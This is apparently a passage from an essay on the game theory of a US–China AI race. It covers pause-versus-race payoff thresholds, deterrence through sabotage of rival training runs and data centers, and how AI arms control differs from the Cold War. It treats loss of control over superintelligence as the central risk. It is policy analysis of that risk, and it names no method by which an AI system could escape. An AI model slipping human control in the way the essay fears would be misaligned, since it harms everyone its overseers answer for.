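- σ is the uncertainty about who will win. The higher it is, the less a head start matters.

Racing gives a country an extra 0.15 of capability against a rival that pauses. For evenly matched countries, with B = 0.15/σ, the conditions are:

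Pausing is the best reply to a pause if C ≥ (W/0.3)(1 − e^(−B)) − 1

Pausing is the best reply to racing if C ≥ (0.85W/0.3)(e^B − 1) − 1

If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.2, the two thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16. Here are the payoffs to one country when C is 1, between the thresholds:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.500 | 0.219 |
| It races | 0.475 | 0.275 |

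This is an assurance game, in which each country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 70% likely to do the same. If C is below 0.76, both race. If C is above 2.16, meaning that a loss of control would be a little more than twice as bad as victory would be good, each does better by pausing whatever the other does. That threshold is low if a loss of control could mean human extinction.

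A head start changes the result. If one country leads by 0.2, slightly more than racing can gain, the thresholds give a different middle region:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Evenly matched | One country leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both pause or both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 1.8 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

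When C is 1, the leader would pause even alone, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. When C is 1.8, the laggard can be sure enough of the leader's caution to pause too, whereas evenly matched countries would still need to trust each other. Reducing the winner's advantage, W, from 1 to 0.7 also helps, because it lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched countries to 0.23 and 1.22. More certainty about who will win raises them, to 1.59 and 8.86 when σ is 0.1 and W is 1.

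The model may overstate the benefits of a pause. In the model, two countries that pause still compete, and one of them eventually gets superintelligence with no risk. A real moratorium might last for decades without solving the control problem, or one country might cheat. But racing would also be less attractive than the model implies if the loser of the first race could later build a dangerous system of its own.

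Each government's decision depends on how bad it believes a loss of control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that concern is growing, citing opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and an international summit that year. This evidence is out of date for America, where Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His remarks since then suggest that he thinks the winner's advantage is large and the harm from losing control fairly small, and both beliefs favor racing.

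In its essay on the same model, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven contrasts superintelligence with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders could test whether it worked, and it endangered its target, whereas a superintelligence might endanger its builder even if it had all the abilities the builder wanted. A government that still thinks of AI as a weapon may therefore miss the main reason to pause.

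### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect countries to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one country tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centers if those failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation. They recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centers away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

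An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails in AI. If a rival's victory would mean the loss of sovereignty, a government may accept even a high risk of ruin to avoid it, so a threat of more ruin has little effect. This applies the reasoning behind Tan's "suicide region" to governments.

One reply is that sabotage doesn't have to frighten the rival to work, because it can stop the project. A government that can stop its rival's project also has less need to race in self-defense. The earlier example of an AI race illustrates this. Winning is worth 10, losing control costs 90, and there is a 20% chance of losing control. Suppose a country sees its rival racing and can do nothing, race too, or attempt sabotage, which works 80% of the time and costs 5 in retaliation:

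| Payoff from losing safely | Do nothing | Race too | Attempt sabotage | Highest cost at which sabotage still beats racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −18 | −10.2 | 12.8 |
| −90 | −90 | −50 | −23 | 32 |

In the bottom row, losing is as bad as disaster, as in the Lowy Institute's objection. Sabotage is still better than racing, and by a wider margin. A country terrified of losing would carry out its threat even if doing so hurt it badly, which makes the threat more believable. This answers the objection, but such a country would also accept a greater risk of war.

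The reply depends on sabotage working. In this example, racing becomes the better choice if sabotage succeeds less than half the time. Destroying a data center doesn't destroy the ideas behind a model, and the owner may have copies of the model elsewhere. A country also has to know a dash has begun. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. An ordinary commercial training run could look like a dash, and a secret project could go unnoticed.

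The objection also assumes that the winner's advantage would be overwhelming. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear arsenal. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons could lose the AI race and keep its sovereignty, which would weaken both the pressure to race and the reason for sabotage. But governments might still race or resort to sabotage out of fear before they knew whether he was right.

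### How this differs from the Cold War

AI differs from the American and Soviet arms race in ways that mostly make restraint harder:

| | Cold War nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of players | Two dominant governments | Two leading countries, but several companies in each | Harder |
| Ownership | Governments owned the weapons | Companies own the models and most of the chips | Harder to agree on, but easier to enforce at home |
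| Counting | Satellites could count missile launchers | Data centers are visible, but models and research are not | Harder |
| Commercial value | The weapons earned nothing | Customers pay for AI | Mostly harder |

The number of developers matters less if each government can control its own companies. Trump said that no other country was close to America and China, so an agreement between the two might cover most frontier development. Without such an agreement, each company has several rivals, and one careless developer can undermine the others' restraint.

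During the Cold War, private contractors built many American weapons and lobbied for more, but the government was the only lawful customer and could stop buying. A government can't end AI development by refusing to buy, because AI companies also sell to businesses and the public. But it can force a private company to accept inspections, fine it or take it to court, whereas America could inspect Soviet weapons sites only with Soviet agreement. Employees can also leave and speak publicly, as Coxon did at Anthropic, but outsiders are much less likely to learn about a secret government project this way.

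Counting the chips available to a country's developers has become harder, partly because developers can rent chips abroad. An inspector who counted every chip inside China would miss those that Chinese developers rent elsewhere. American restrictions on renting may push more of the computing power they use into China, where it would be easier to attribute to Chinese companies but harder for Americans to inspect.

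AI's commercial value removes one of the main reasons for arms control. Missiles cost both superpowers money, so each could save by agreeing to build fewer. Limiting AI might mean giving up income, which Trump objects to when he talks about trillions of dollars of value. Trade also gives each country something to lose, since American companies want Chinese customers and Chinese developers want American chips. But both governments have been reducing that dependence, America by restricting sales and China by holding back approval for imports, so they will have less leverage if they ever try to negotiate a common limit.
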